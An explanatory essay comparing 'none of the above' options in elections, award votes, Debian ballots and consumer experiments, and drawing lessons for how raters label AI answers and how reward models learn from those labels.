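In November 2024 the empty box won in the city of Pangkalpinang and the neighbouring regency (district) of Bangka, both on the island of Bangka. Antara's *Penghitungan suara KPU kotak kosong unggul di Pilwako Pangkalpinang* (2024) reports a complete but provisional count for Pangkalpinang of 48,528 votes (58%) for the empty box and 35,177 for Maulan Aklil and his running mate. Aklil was the incumbent (VOI, *When A Single Candidate Falls Faced With An Empty Box In Pangkalpinang*), so voters knew his record in office.

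The reruns came much sooner than Makassar's. Within eight days of the vote, a parliamentary commission agreed to hold them on 27 August 2025, according to VOI's *Commission II Asks The Ministry Of Home Affairs To Appoint The Best*. The commission also asked the Home Affairs Ministry to appoint the best available people as acting heads. Pangkalpinang's election commission confirmed the city's result on 2 September, in KPU Kota Pangkalpinang's *Penetapan Hasil Pemilihan Walikota dan Wakil Walikota Pangkalpinang Ulang Tahun 2025*. Saparudin became mayor of Pangkalpinang and Fery Insani became head of Bangka, so neither of the candidates who lost to the empty box took office.

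### Rules elsewhere

Other places combine these choices differently. Bangladesh introduced a "no" vote for all seats in 2008, dropped it the next year and brought back a narrower version in 2025. The Indian state of Haryana joined Maharashtra in making NOTA binding in municipal elections. Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, offers the option only where there are no more candidates than seats.

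| Place | Where voters can reject everyone | What triggers a rerun | Rule for the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | All races except presidential run-offs | Over half of valid votes are blank | New candidates for single posts; one rerun only |
| Indonesia | Local races with one pair | The pair gets half of valid votes or fewer | The losers may stand again |
| Bangladesh, 2008 | All seats | At least half of votes are "no" | New election |
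| Bangladesh, 2025 | Seats with one candidate | "No" beats the candidate | New election |
| Maharashtra | Municipal seats | NOTA gets the most votes | The losers may stand again; one rerun only |
| Haryana | Municipal seats | NOTA gets the most votes | Candidates with fewer votes than NOTA may not stand; one rerun only |
| Jersey | Uncontested seats | "None" gets the most votes | New election |

Limiting the option to uncontested seats avoids reruns where voters already have a choice, but it doesn't help voters who find every candidate in a contested race unacceptable.

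### Do voters get better candidates?

The main argument for a binding option is that parties will take rejection seriously only if it can make them lose the election. Jaime Amín, one of the Colombian reform's supporters, wanted to give the blank vote "teeth". A party that fears losing to the blank vote has a reason to nominate someone more acceptable. If this works, the benefit would appear in ordinary elections and be easy to miss in a study of reruns.

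In Indonesia, however, the threat of a rerun does not seem to have stopped parties from uniting behind one candidate. One-candidate races rose from 3 in 2015 to 37 in 2024, although more places voted in 2024. The empty box won only 3 of about 90 such races over that period, so a lone candidate was unlikely to lose.

The reruns usually gave voters more choice. The number of candidates rose from one to six in Bello, from two to six in Cabrera and from one to four in Makassar. This was a gain in places where party deals or disqualifications had narrowed the ballot.

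There is less evidence that the winners were better. Bello elected another candidate from the same political family, and Makassar first elected the disqualified mayor and later the man it had rejected. Palacio Vélez concludes that the blank vote made a lasting difference only in Cabrera, where it allowed elections to resume. That conclusion is about local politics. A fair test of the winners' quality would also compare how they governed with how the rejected candidates would have governed, which nobody can observe.

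### Cost, vacancy, deadlock and organised spoiling

Fingerprint checks alone were expected to cost 1,097 million pesos for the rerun in Bello, according to Ámbito Jurídico's *$1.097 millones costará la implementación de herramientas biométricas en Bello*. That was over half a million US dollars at the time, or about two dollars per eligible voter. This expense came from a new law requiring such checks from the next election onwards, and a rerun without them would have been cheaper.

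The length of a vacancy depends mostly on when the rerun is scheduled. Bello voted in October, held its rerun seven weeks later and had a mayor ready when the new term began in January. Makassar had to wait for the next round of local elections, over two years after the first vote. A short, fixed deadline for the rerun removes much of this objection, though it gives parties less time to find good candidates.

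None of the four Colombian towns rejected every candidate twice, so repeated deadlock has been less of a problem than critics feared. Colombia allows only one rerun, so a second rejection would still have produced a mayor. In Bello, about thirty campaigners promoted the blank vote again before the rerun. Palacio Vélez recounts that they told the news site La Silla Vacía they were being paid but did not know by whom.

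The more serious objection is that a group can organise blank votes to force a new election. In Susa, Bello and Tinjacá, the campaign for the blank vote came from people whose own candidate was missing from the ballot. A higher threshold would not necessarily stop this, because a politician with majority support can also organise a majority of blank votes. Barring the original candidates from the rerun makes the tactic more attractive, because a successful campaign then removes the opposition as well as reopening nominations.

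Whether this is an abuse depends on why the candidate was missing. A rerun lets voters correct the ballot if party deals or minor technicalities kept a popular person out, but it lets them get around the rules if that person was disqualified for good reason. Tinjacá can be seen either way, because most voters seem to have wanted Sierra, but the law had excluded him to prevent relatives of public officials from gaining an unfair advantage.

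In either case, the rejections are weak evidence about the candidates on the ballot, because a voter in Tinjacá could reject two tolerable candidates hoping to get a favourite. Raters could do the same if rejecting a set of answers produced a new set. Their rejections would then show that they expected something better, but not that the first answers were unacceptable.

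## The Hugo Awards and Debian: ranking "none" among the candidates

A ranked ballot that lists "none" alongside the candidates lets voters show both which candidates they prefer and which they would accept. Voters can place "none" anywhere in the order, and its position marks their acceptance threshold. Someone who ranks "A, none, B" accepts A, rejects B and prefers A to B. In Colombia, by contrast, someone who votes blank cannot also show which candidate is the least bad, and someone who picks a candidate cannot show whether any of the others would be tolerable.

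The Hugo Awards and Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, both let voters rank "none" among the candidates. They count the ballots differently, so the same ballots can produce different winners.

### How the Hugo Awards count "No Award"

Members of the World Science Fiction Society (WSFS) vote for the Hugos each year. The society's constitution (WSFS, 2024) requires every category on the final ballot to list "No Award" and administrators to treat it as a finalist. According to the Hugo Awards' *The Voting System*, voters who rank "No Award" consider the finalists above it worthy of a Hugo and the others unworthy.

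The count is an instant runoff with an extra step:

1. Administrators count each ballot for its first choice. A finalist with more than half of the votes becomes the provisional winner.
2. If nobody has more than half, they eliminate whichever option has the fewest votes and move its ballots to their next choices. They repeat this until one option has a majority of the ballots still in play.
3. They then compare the provisional winner with No Award on all the ballots. If more voters ranked No Award higher, nobody gets the award.

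No Award usually drops out during the second step, and its ballots transfer to any finalists ranked below it. A voter who ranks a finalist below No Award can therefore still help that finalist win.

The final check matters because first choices undercount rejections. A voter who ranks "A, No Award, B" rejects B, but the first count records only a vote for A. In the 2026 Best Novel race, 14 people put No Award first, while 61 ranked it above the winning book, according to LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards* (2026). The winner still passed easily, with 1,521 votes. In each of that year's 21 categories, No Award received 1–6% of first choices and finished last.

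### The 2015 vote

No Award did far better in 2015, after organised groups circulated slates, lists of works for their supporters to nominate. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (2016) explains that members at the time nominated works they thought deserving, without ranking them, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists.

These rules favoured people who agreed on a list in advance, because everyone else's nominations were scattered. In Best Short Story, 1,174 members nominated 728 different works. The five finalists received between 132 and 226 nominations each, and the next work received 76, according to the *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015) from Sasquan, the World Science Fiction Convention that ran that year's vote.

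In the final round, 5,950 people voted, and No Award won five categories on the first count. It had won only five times before, most recently in 1977, according to The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Award Winners Announced* (2015).

| Category | Valid votes | No Award first | Leading finalist | No Award voters who ranked a finalist below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novella | 5,337 | 3,495 (65%) | 556 | 471 (13%) |
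| Short Story | 5,267 | 3,053 (58%) | 874 | 487 (16%) |
| Related Work | 4,901 | 3,259 (66%) | 595 | 327 (10%) |
| Editor, Short Form | 4,850 | 2,672 (55%) | 873 | 342 (13%) |
| Editor, Long Form | 4,907 | 2,496 (51%) | 1,216 | 314 (13%) |

The last column comes from Sasquan's count for second place. Administrators removed No Award from every ballot, counted again and reported how many ballots had no choices left. Across the five categories, about 87% of the ballots with No Award first listed nothing else, although voters could have ranked the finalists they rejected. Some voters may not have read the works. Others had a tactical reason to stop, since a finalist ranked below No Award would receive their vote if No Award was eliminated.

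Best Novelette was closer. No Award led the first count with 1,732 votes, ahead of Thomas Olde Heuvelt's "The Day the World Turned Upside Down" with 1,700. As the other four finalists were eliminated, the story gained more of their votes than No Award did, and it won by 2,618 to 2,078.

This race also contains real examples of the ranking "A, none, B". When administrators removed the winning story to find second place, No Award's first-count total rose from 1,732 to 3,089. The extra 1,357 votes came from people who had ranked the story first and No Award second, 80% of the story's first-choice supporters. A single-vote ballot would have recorded their support for the story but not their rejection of the other four finalists.

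Voters clearly used the option against the slates. Outside the two film and television categories, no slate finalist beat No Award, according to From the Heart of Europe's *Hugo Awards 2015* (2015). It is less clear how many voters thought the works were bad and how many objected to the way the works had reached the ballot. The novelist George R. R. Martin argued at the time for ranking No Award among the finalists on their merits, and opposed the "nuclear option" of voting for it blindly.

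Even in a quiet year, voters can rank No Award first for reasons other than quality. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo Administrators' Report* (2026) notes that in a new category, a first-choice vote for No Award is often a protest against the category itself. Anyone who reads the cut-off as a judgement of quality has to make sure that voters, or raters, are using it that way.

### Debian's default option

Debian's developers elect a leader each year and vote on policy. Their ballots include "None of the above", which Debian calls the default option. Debian (2022) states in its constitution that voters find the options they rank above it acceptable and those below it unacceptable.

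Unlike the Hugos, Debian tests every proposal against "none" before it compares the proposals with each other. Write $V(A,D)$ for the number of voters who rank proposal $A$ above the default option $D$, and $V(D,A)$ for the number who rank them the other way round. Proposal $A$ survives only if

$$V(A,D) > V(D,A) \quad\text{and}\quad V(A,D) \ge N \times V(D,A).$$

For most proposals $N$ is 1, so a simple majority is enough. $N$ is 2 for overriding the project's Technical Committee, and 3 for changing the constitution or replacing one of Debian's founding documents. A minimum number of voters must also rank the proposal above the default. For general votes this minimum is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, or 48 voters if there are 1,000 developers.

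Debian then compares the surviving proposals in pairs. A proposal that beats each of the others wins. If there is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Debian first ignores the defeat with the fewest votes on the winning side.

Suppose 100 people vote on an amendment to the constitution and a milder policy statement. They prefer the amendment to "none" by 70 to 30, and the statement to "none" by 60 to 40. The amendment needs at least three times as many votes as "none", or 75 to 25 here, so Debian drops it. The statement wins, even though voters prefer the amendment to it by 55 to 45. Debian can raise the standard for risky decisions this way without changing how voters fill in the ballot.

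In August 2026, developers voted on eight proposals about the use of large language models in Debian. Voters preferred allowing AI-assisted contributions with conditions to a complete ban by 273 to 111, and 267 ranked the conditional proposal above "none", compared with 144 for the ban (Debian, 2026). The comparisons with "none" show how many voters found each proposal acceptable, while the head-to-head count shows only which of the two they preferred. A third proposal, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", won the vote, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*.

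If "none" wins a leadership election, Debian repeats the election until a candidate wins, whereas Colombia stops after one rerun. "None" did not come close to winning in 2026, when the only candidate for leader, Sruthi Chandran, beat it by 289 to 50 (Debian, 2026).

### "Re-open nominations", and three results from the same ballots

Many student unions in Britain include "Re-open nominations", or RON, on their ranked ballots. If it wins, the union looks for new candidates. Unions usually count RON as an ordinary candidate, so if it comes last, its votes transfer to the voters' next choices, and there is no final check like the one in the Hugos.

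That difference can decide an election. Suppose 100 people vote on candidates A, B and C, and leave blank anyone they rank below "none":

- 42 people rank "A, none".
- 30 people rank "C, B, none".
- 28 people rank "B, none".

Nobody put "none" first, so an instant runoff eliminates it immediately. B is eliminated next, with 28 votes, and those ballots list no remaining candidates. A then leads C by 42 to 30.

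| Rule | What happens to "none" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RON as an ordinary candidate | It drops out in the first round | A wins |
| Hugo Awards | It returns for a final check and beats A by 58 to 42 | Nobody wins |
| Debian | It eliminates A by 58 to 42 and C by 70 to 30, but loses to B by 58 to 42 | B wins |

The student union elects a candidate most voters rejected. The Hugo rule prevents that, but it tests only the provisional winner, so it misses B, the one candidate most voters accepted. Debian's rule elects B because it applies the threshold before choosing a winner. A system choosing among AI answers could likewise discard the unacceptable answers first and then return the best of the rest.

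### Is the option redundant?

OpaVote, an online voting service, advises organisations not to put "none" on a ranked ballot. It argues that voters can already reject candidates by leaving them unranked, and that the organisation can leave the post vacant unless the leading candidate appears on a majority of ballots. An extra option complicates the ballot and the count.

In the example above, OpaVote's rule gives the same result as the Hugos' rule. Only 42 of the 100 ballots rank A, so nobody wins. If every voter leaves out exactly the candidates they reject, leaving a candidate out has the same effect in that final check as ranking them below "none".

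But people also leave candidates out for other reasons. Suppose the 58 people who didn't rank A had never heard of A. Their ballots would be "C, B" and "B", and OpaVote's rule would still reject A, although nobody had objected. Under the Hugo rule as the awards' website explains it, a ballot that ranks neither A nor No Award does not count in the final check, so A would pass by 42 to 0. OpaVote says organisations must warn voters that a blank counts as rejection. With that warning, the rule works for voters who know every candidate, but other voters must still endorse or reject candidates they don't know.

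Even with an explicit "none" option, voters can be confused about what a blank means. The Hugo website says that voters who rank No Award have in effect voted against every finalist they leave blank, but Seattle Worldcon 2025's *General Voting Information (Closed)* told voters that such a ballot would not count for or against those finalists. Debian's rule can also mislead voters, because leaving a proposal blank rejects it only if the voter has ranked "None of the above", as Debian's instructions for a vote explained (Debian, 2022).

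A voter who leaves rejected candidates blank also cannot rank them against each other. In that 2022 vote, on how Debian's installer should handle firmware that is not free software, one developer published a full ballot (gwolf, 2022). It ranked four proposals above "None of the above" and two below it. The sixth choice was a single installer that included the firmware, and the seventh was to keep such installers out of Debian. Under OpaVote's scheme, the developer would have had to accept at least one of those two proposals to show which they preferred.

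Most No Award voters in 2015 recorded no such order, which supports OpaVote's claim about how people use these ballots. Losing that order may not matter much when electing an officer, but it matters more when training a reward model, which could learn from a comparison between two bad answers.

### From a ballot to a labelling form

A rater could use the same kind of ballot for AI answers. Suppose the rater ranks "A, none, B". That ranking contains three comparisons:

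1. A is better than "none", so A is acceptable.
2. "None" is better than B, so B is unacceptable.
3. A is better than B.

A forced ranking of the same two answers gives only the third comparison, A over B. This comparison follows from the other two, since anyone who accepts A and rejects B must prefer A to B. Including "none" in the ranking adds the position of the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

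A forced choice of A over B combines three different judgements:

| Full ranking | A acceptable? | B acceptable? | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, none | Yes | Yes | A over B |
| A, none, B | Yes | No | A over B |
| none, A, B | No | No | A over B |

Two correct definitions belong in the first row, and two wrong boiling points belong in the last. A ranking with a cut-off distinguishes these cases and still records which answer ranks higher in each pair.

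The same method works for longer lists. A forced ranking of $n$ answers contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and including "none" adds $n$ more, one for each answer. Four answers give 10 comparisons instead of 6, and nine give 45 instead of 36. The rater only has to place one more item. A developer can fit scores to these comparisons by giving "none" a fixed score of zero.

The form would not record how far an answer is from the threshold. An answer just below the threshold and a dangerous one would both rank below "none", though their order would still show which is worse. Raters may also set the threshold at different levels, so the instructions need to define an acceptable answer, for example as one that could go to a user without correction.

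The form should also have a separate "cannot judge" button, so that raters don't have to use a blank for both ignorance and rejection. Because so few No Award voters ranked anything below it, a developer who wants comparisons between bad answers should probably require raters to finish the ranking. Some of those forced comparisons would be guesses. Debian lets voters rank options equally, and a form could let raters do the same with answers they find equally bad.

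## Consumer experiments: how a "none" option changes choices between products

Giving raters a "none" option might change which of two answers they think is better. Marketing researchers have studied this possibility with products since the 1990s, because shoppers can buy nothing, while people in product surveys often have to pick something. If the option does change which answer raters favor, a reward model trained on their choices would learn different preferences than one trained on forced choices.

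### What the independence assumption predicts

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. If 60 pick A and 40 pick B, the odds of A over B are 3 to 2. The developer then adds a "none" button, and 50 raters use it. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, A and B each lose half their votes. A keeps 30 and B keeps 20, so the odds are still 3 to 2.

The gap between A's and B's scores is the same with or without the button. In the forced choice, A scores $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ above B. With the button, and with the score of "none" fixed at zero, A scores $\ln(30/50) = -0.51$ and B scores $\ln(20/50) = -0.92$, which is again a gap of 0.41. The developer also learns how each answer compares with "none".

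The assumption fails if the "none" button takes a larger share of one response's votes than of the other's. For example, A might be vague and B specific, and many raters might have picked A only because they had to pick something. If 40 of A's 60 voters and 10 of B's 40 switch to "none", A keeps 20 votes and B keeps 30. A reward model trained on the remaining votes would learn that B is better.

This reversal could happen without anyone changing their mind. A's supporters may have higher standards and so choose "none" more often, which leaves the remaining votes to an unrepresentative group. The uneven pattern that Ujhelyi and colleagues estimated for India arises this way, because their model holds each voter's tastes fixed. A developer can avoid the problem by asking every rater for a preference, including those who reject both answers.

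The button might also change how individual raters compare A with B. That would be harder to deal with, because the developer would have to decide which of two real preferences the reward model should learn.

### When shoppers choose nothing

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, reports seven studies of when students declined to choose. In one of them, 300 students looked over five products on sale and then imagined visiting a shop that stocked only one or two of the five. They could buy there or go elsewhere. Because everyone had already seen all five, the shop's selection taught them nothing new about the market. These are the results for cordless phones:

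| Phones in the shop | Bought a phone | Bought nothing | "Nothing" predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractive phone | 64% | 36% | not applicable |
| An equally attractive phone added | 52% | 48% | 22% |
| An inferior phone added | 79% | 21% | 35% |

The predictions come from the top row, where 64% bought a lone phone and 36% refused it. They assume that the ratio of refusals to purchases of that phone stays at 36 to 64 when another phone is added. An equally attractive second phone would draw as many buyers as the first, so refusals should fall to 36 out of 164, or 22%, but they rose to 48%. The inferior phone, which only 2% bought, should have made almost no difference, but refusals fell by 15 points and the good phone's share rose from 64% to 77%.

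The figures for phones alone are imprecise because each group had about 75 students. Across four products, adding an equally attractive rival raised refusals by an average of 12 points, while adding an inferior one lowered them by 19. An earlier study with 190 students and different products found corresponding changes of 11 and 14 points.

Dhar argues that people put off a choice when they can't tell which product is best. He asked 30 students to think aloud as they chose. Those who chose neither of two similar products voiced an average of 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other. Those who chose a product voiced 2.6 about it and 1.4 about the alternative. So the students who chose neither mostly liked the products, and their "none" was closer to calling the two equally good than to rejecting both.

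Dhar then changed the task and kept the products the same. In a study of 280 students, letting them take both items cut refusals by an average of 21 points, which is hard to explain if students refused because they thought both were bad. Another 190 students chose between pairs such as two holiday destinations. Those who first rated every feature of both options refused more often, by an average of 17 points. Practice at putting a dollar value on features instead cut refusals by 15 points when the products were close, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points when one was clearly better.

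If raters behave like these students, they will sometimes use the reject button for two good answers when a form has no tie button. The reverse happened with the simulated pendulum, where raters recorded two failures as a tie. Raters might also reject more often if the form has them score qualities such as accuracy and tone before giving a verdict.

There is now good reason to doubt how general these effects are. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reports 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total, of experiments on whether difficult choices make people defer. The researchers say that a robust link between difficulty and deferral has yet to emerge. Itamar Simonson had co-supervised Dhar's doctoral thesis, so the criticism does not come from a rival school. A tie button is still worth having, since it has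 little downside and lets raters record that they are undecided.

### Which products lose the most

Dhar's 1997 studies varied the products on offer and counted how often people declined to choose. Researchers have to show the same products with and without a "none" option to find out whether it changes the order between them. Dhar and Simonson did this in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003). They found that the option drew relatively more choices away from products that were average on every feature and from compromises between two extremes.

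Simonson had already found, in *Choice Based on Reasons*, that brands tend to gain share when they become the compromise option in a set. A shopper who can't decide between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, advanced one can choose the camera in the middle and easily justify it. If the shopper can also leave without buying one, they have less need for a safe choice. Forced choice might favor AI answers that hedge between two positions in the same way, though these experiments did not test that.

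Dhar and Simonson also found that a "none" option strengthened the attraction effect, in which a product gains share when a clearly worse version of it joins the set. Frederick, Baskin and Lee (2014) argue in *The Limits of Attraction* that the effect may be confined to products described entirely in numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. It usually did not appear when people tasted a drink or could see one of the features for themselves. The finding therefore matters less for AI answers, because raters read the answers they compare, which is closer to tasting a drink than to seeing a product described in numbers.

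A "none" option may affect how people choose even if they never pick it. *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) proposes that people in a forced choice consider only which product is best, while people who can refuse also consider which products meet their minimum needs. In the paper's experiments, the option led people to judge products more one at a time and less feature by feature. People also gave more weight to features that are meaningful without a comparison and to features close to the minimum they needed.

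For example, suppose a buyer needs a laptop battery that lasts five hours, and one laptop's lasts four while another's lasts six. If the buyer has to pick one, they weigh the extra two hours against price and speed. If they can refuse both, they may rule out the four-hour laptop because its battery doesn't last long enough.

Similarly, a rater might prefer a fluent medical answer with a doubtful dose to a clumsy but correct one. They might reverse that preference if a "none" option makes them consider whether either answer is fit to send. In that case, the ranking given with the "none" option is arguably the better one for a reward model to learn. But if the option changes rankings, a developer who pools old forced choices with new labels collected with a "none" option is mixing answers to two different questions.

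### How a reward model can learn the wrong order

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when a reward model assumes independence and the data violate it. In its simplest example, the task is to guess someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each win half the time. If "feline" is added as a third guess, a model that assumes independence gives each word a third, so the share for "dog" falls even though just as many people prefer dogs.

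The experiment used a single question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 mostly gave concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the raters, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked GPT-4's answers in about 70% of cases.

The researchers trained a small reward model on 800 comparisons, each between a concise answer and an informative one. It identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They trained another on 800 sets of four answers, each with one concise answer and three informative ones. The second model was right less than half the time and tended to score the concise answers higher.

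Out of 100 choices, the concise answer gets 30 and the three informative answers split the other 70, about 23 each. The training loss treats all four as separate competitors, so the concise answer appears to be the favourite. Scores fitted to these shares predict that it would win 56% of direct comparisons with an informative answer, but the true figure is 30%.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs, in which the winner beats each of the others, but warn that this may also have flaws. It does not help in this example, because the 30 choices of the concise answer give it 90 wins over informative answers, while the 70 choices of an informative answer produce only 70 wins over the concise one. The concise answer therefore still wins 56% of its pairs. Full rankings solve the problem, because raters who want information would place all three informative answers above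 the concise one. The informative answers would then have 210 wins against 90, or the correct 70%.

The experiment used simulated raters and did not include a "none" option. It is still relevant because the standard reward-model method failed only when raters chose among more than two options, and adding a "none" option to a pair of answers gives raters three options.

Suppose half of raters would accept an answer. If 100 raters choose between it and "none", it gets 50 votes and scores $\ln(50/50) = 0$. If a near-copy is added, the answer and the copy get 25 votes each and "none" still gets 50. Both answers now score $\ln(25/50) = -0.69$, although neither has become worse. This could easily happen, because chatbots often produce near-copies when they answer the same prompt several times.

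### Asking for a preference, then for acceptance

When "none" is listed alongside the products, people who choose it also leave no record of which product they preferred. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) studied a two-step format that records this preference. People first pick the best product in a forced choice, then choose again with "none" available.

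The two-step form helps most when people often choose "none", though it makes the task longer. Diener, Orme and Yardley (2006) give figures from earlier work on the method, in conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software, a maker of survey software. When people chose "none" 12% of the time, the two-step form cut model error by 25%, so 130 respondents provided as much information as 180 would have without it. When they chose "none" 33% of the time, it cut error by 55%, and 130 respondents provided as much information as 290.

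Brazell and colleagues also tested whether offering "none" changes how people rank the products. They used conjoint surveys, in which people choose repeatedly between invented products so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. In two such surveys, adding or removing "none" produced little systematic violation of independence. Use of "none" was also more closely related to how attractive the products were than to how hard the decision was. A developer would want the same from a reject button.

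This result and Dhar and Simonson's can both hold, because the two kinds of study use different product sets. Psychologists design sets to include a compromise or an obviously inferior option, to test whether it affects choices. A conjoint survey varies features across many sets, so sets like these make up a smaller part of the data. Comparisons of AI answers are more like the surveys, because developers rarely plan how the answers in a set will relate to each other. A "none" option is therefore less likely, on average, to change the ranking of answers much, though it could still do so for particular kinds of answer.

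According to Sawtooth Software, people choose "none" much more often in the two-step form than with a single button. The company's proceedings present this as an advantage, because ordinary surveys tend to understate how often shoppers buy nothing. But a reward model's acceptance threshold then depends partly on the layout of the form, so rejection rates from the two designs are not comparable.

The wording of the acceptance question matters too. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that people applied their budget when deciding whether to buy, but not when picking a favourite. Someone might therefore pick an expensive camera and decline to buy it, yet still be willing to buy the cheaper one. If the form asks only about the favourite, a "no" does not show that they would reject every option. A rater could likewise pick the more insightful of two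 answers, then call it unacceptable because of one dangerous error, even though the duller answer would have been acceptable. Asking whether each answer is acceptable avoids this problem.

A developer must also choose a formula for the acceptance question. Let $V_i$ be the score of the chosen answer and $V_0$ the score of "none". The probability of acceptance can depend on the chosen answer alone, or on every answer $j$ in the set:

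$$P_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_i}+e^{V_0}}, \qquad P_{\text{all}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{V_j}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}+e^{V_0}}.$$

With two equally good answers and 50% acceptance, the formula for the chosen answer puts both level with "none". The formula for all answers has the near-copy problem again, so it puts two such answers 0.69 below "none" and four such answers 1.39 below.

Diener, Orme and Yardley nevertheless recommend the formula for all answers, because they believe that people do weigh "none" against several products. In two real surveys, it also predicted the whole group's choices more closely than the formula for the chosen answer, with average errors of 3.0 against 6.1 in one and 2.7 against 3.4 in the other. It had no clear advantage in predicting each person's choices. It was right 59% of the time against 57% in the first survey, but 62% against 65% in the second. Market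 researchers want to forecast what people will buy from a range of products. For a developer who wants to know whether one answer is fit to send, the formula for the chosen answer is better, because that answer's score should not fall just because the form showed three others.

### From cameras and flats to AI answers

Raters should hesitate less than shoppers, because a shopper pays for a product and has to live with it, while a rater usually has little personally at stake in a single comparison. In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015) found in seven experiments that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when the delay cost them money. The exception was a choice with one clearly dominant option.

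Working quickly can cause other problems, but it may also make raters less likely to use "none" to express indecision. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis report that, across five studies, time pressure reduced deferral when the choice was difficult but not when it was easy.

Shoppers who decline to buy can also look elsewhere, as Dhar's students could by going to another shop. A rater who rejects both answers normally sees no replacements, unless the project reruns the prompt. Without replacements, the rater has no reason to reject both in the hope of something better, the hope that explains much of the blank vote in Tinjacá.

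Raters, like shoppers, have difficulty knowing what "none" stands for. Declining to buy makes sense only if the shopper has some idea of what other shops charge. *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis* (Hung, Kurz and colleagues, 2025) found that people who lacked this knowledge inferred market prices from the survey. This changed the estimated value of brands, but not of other product features.

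Similarly, a rater without a clear definition of "acceptable" could base their standard on the answers they have just seen. The score of "none" would then vary, although the usual model fixes it at zero. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) covers models in which the value of the outside option depends on the set shown. Such models could represent this shift, but a written standard with examples would address its cause.

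Uneven rejection does not depend on money or ownership, so it is the effect most likely to carry over to comparisons of model answers. Raters with high standards may prefer different answers from raters with low standards. A developer could test for this by randomly assigning raters to a forced choice, a single "none" button or the two-step form, with the same pairs of answers in each group. If the odds of choosing A over B shift only with the single button, raters who favor one answer are probably rejecting both more often than raters who favor the other. If the odds also shift in the preference question of the two-step form, expecting to judge acceptability has changed how raters compare answers.

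## HelpSteer: rejected pairs of answers are dropped from the training data

NVIDIA lets its raters reject both answers in a comparison and then deletes the pairs they reject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 comparisons made this way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same form for an earlier, smaller collection.

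### What the raters had to do

The prompts in the 2025 collection came from people's real conversations with chatbots. Seventeen language models wrote the answers, and the two answers in a pair always came from different models. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair independently. Raters needed a relevant degree to compare answers about science, and experience in software engineering to compare code.

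Raters first scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, on qualities such as correctness and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two answers by picking one of seven labels:

| Label | Recorded as |
|---|---|
| Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better | −3, −2 or −1 |
| Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Neither response is valid | −100 |

The scale has no zero, so raters cannot rate two answers as equal. Wang and colleagues explained in 2024 that they wanted to stop raters from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Raters who think two answers are equally good must mark the shorter one as slightly preferred.

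The guidelines reserve "Neither response is valid" for pairs with "egregious issues", where the answers are so bad that there is no point in naming a winner. In an example from the 2024 guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

Under the 2025 guidelines, raters may reject a pair only if both answers have a helpfulness score of 1 or 2. They cannot reject a pair in which one answer scores 3, even though that answer still misses the user's overall goal in some way. A pair that nobody rejected may therefore contain no answer fit to send to a user.

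The rules also overlap. Raters should reject a pair if neither answer is correct or follows the instructions, but they should also mark a misleading answer as "better" if the other is completely wrong. Two raters could therefore agree about every fault in a pair, follow the rules and still give different labels.

The guidelines require raters to justify each label in 10 to 50 words. Raters who reject both answers must begin by saying that the first is "as unhelpful as" the second, even if they have just given the two answers helpfulness scores of 1 and 2.

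Raters can use a separate set of flags to skip a prompt, for instance because it contains personal data or requires a language they don't speak. This separates most cases where raters can't judge the answers from cases where they reject them. But one flag covers tasks the models can't do, such as summarising a web page without internet access. If a chatbot invents a summary of a page it can't open, its answer is unacceptable, but raters flag the prompt instead of rejecting the answer.

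### From labels to training data

In the 2025 collection, a single rejection deletes a pair, even if the other four raters all preferred the same answer. Wang and colleagues present this as the rule from 2024, but the earlier paper reports that some pairs had fewer than three useful labels because raters had skipped the task or rejected both answers. That could happen only if NVIDIA removed the individual rejections and kept the pair's other labels.

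The stricter rule deletes more pairs as the number of raters grows. If each of $n$ raters independently has a probability $p$ of rejecting a pair, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each rater independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a pair, and one rejection is enough to drop it, the pair is dropped 14% of the time with three raters and 23% with five. Real raters tend to reject the same pairs, so the increase would be smaller. Extra raters should make a dataset more reliable, but here they also remove pairs that most raters found usable.

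The released 2025 data doesn't show how often raters used the label, because NVIDIA removed the rejected pairs. The nearest figure is from 2024, when fewer than 10% of pairs had fewer than three useful labels. This figure combines rejections with skipped tasks. It also misses any pair that only one of five raters rejected, because four labels remained. The true share of pairs with a rejection could therefore be lower or higher than 10%.

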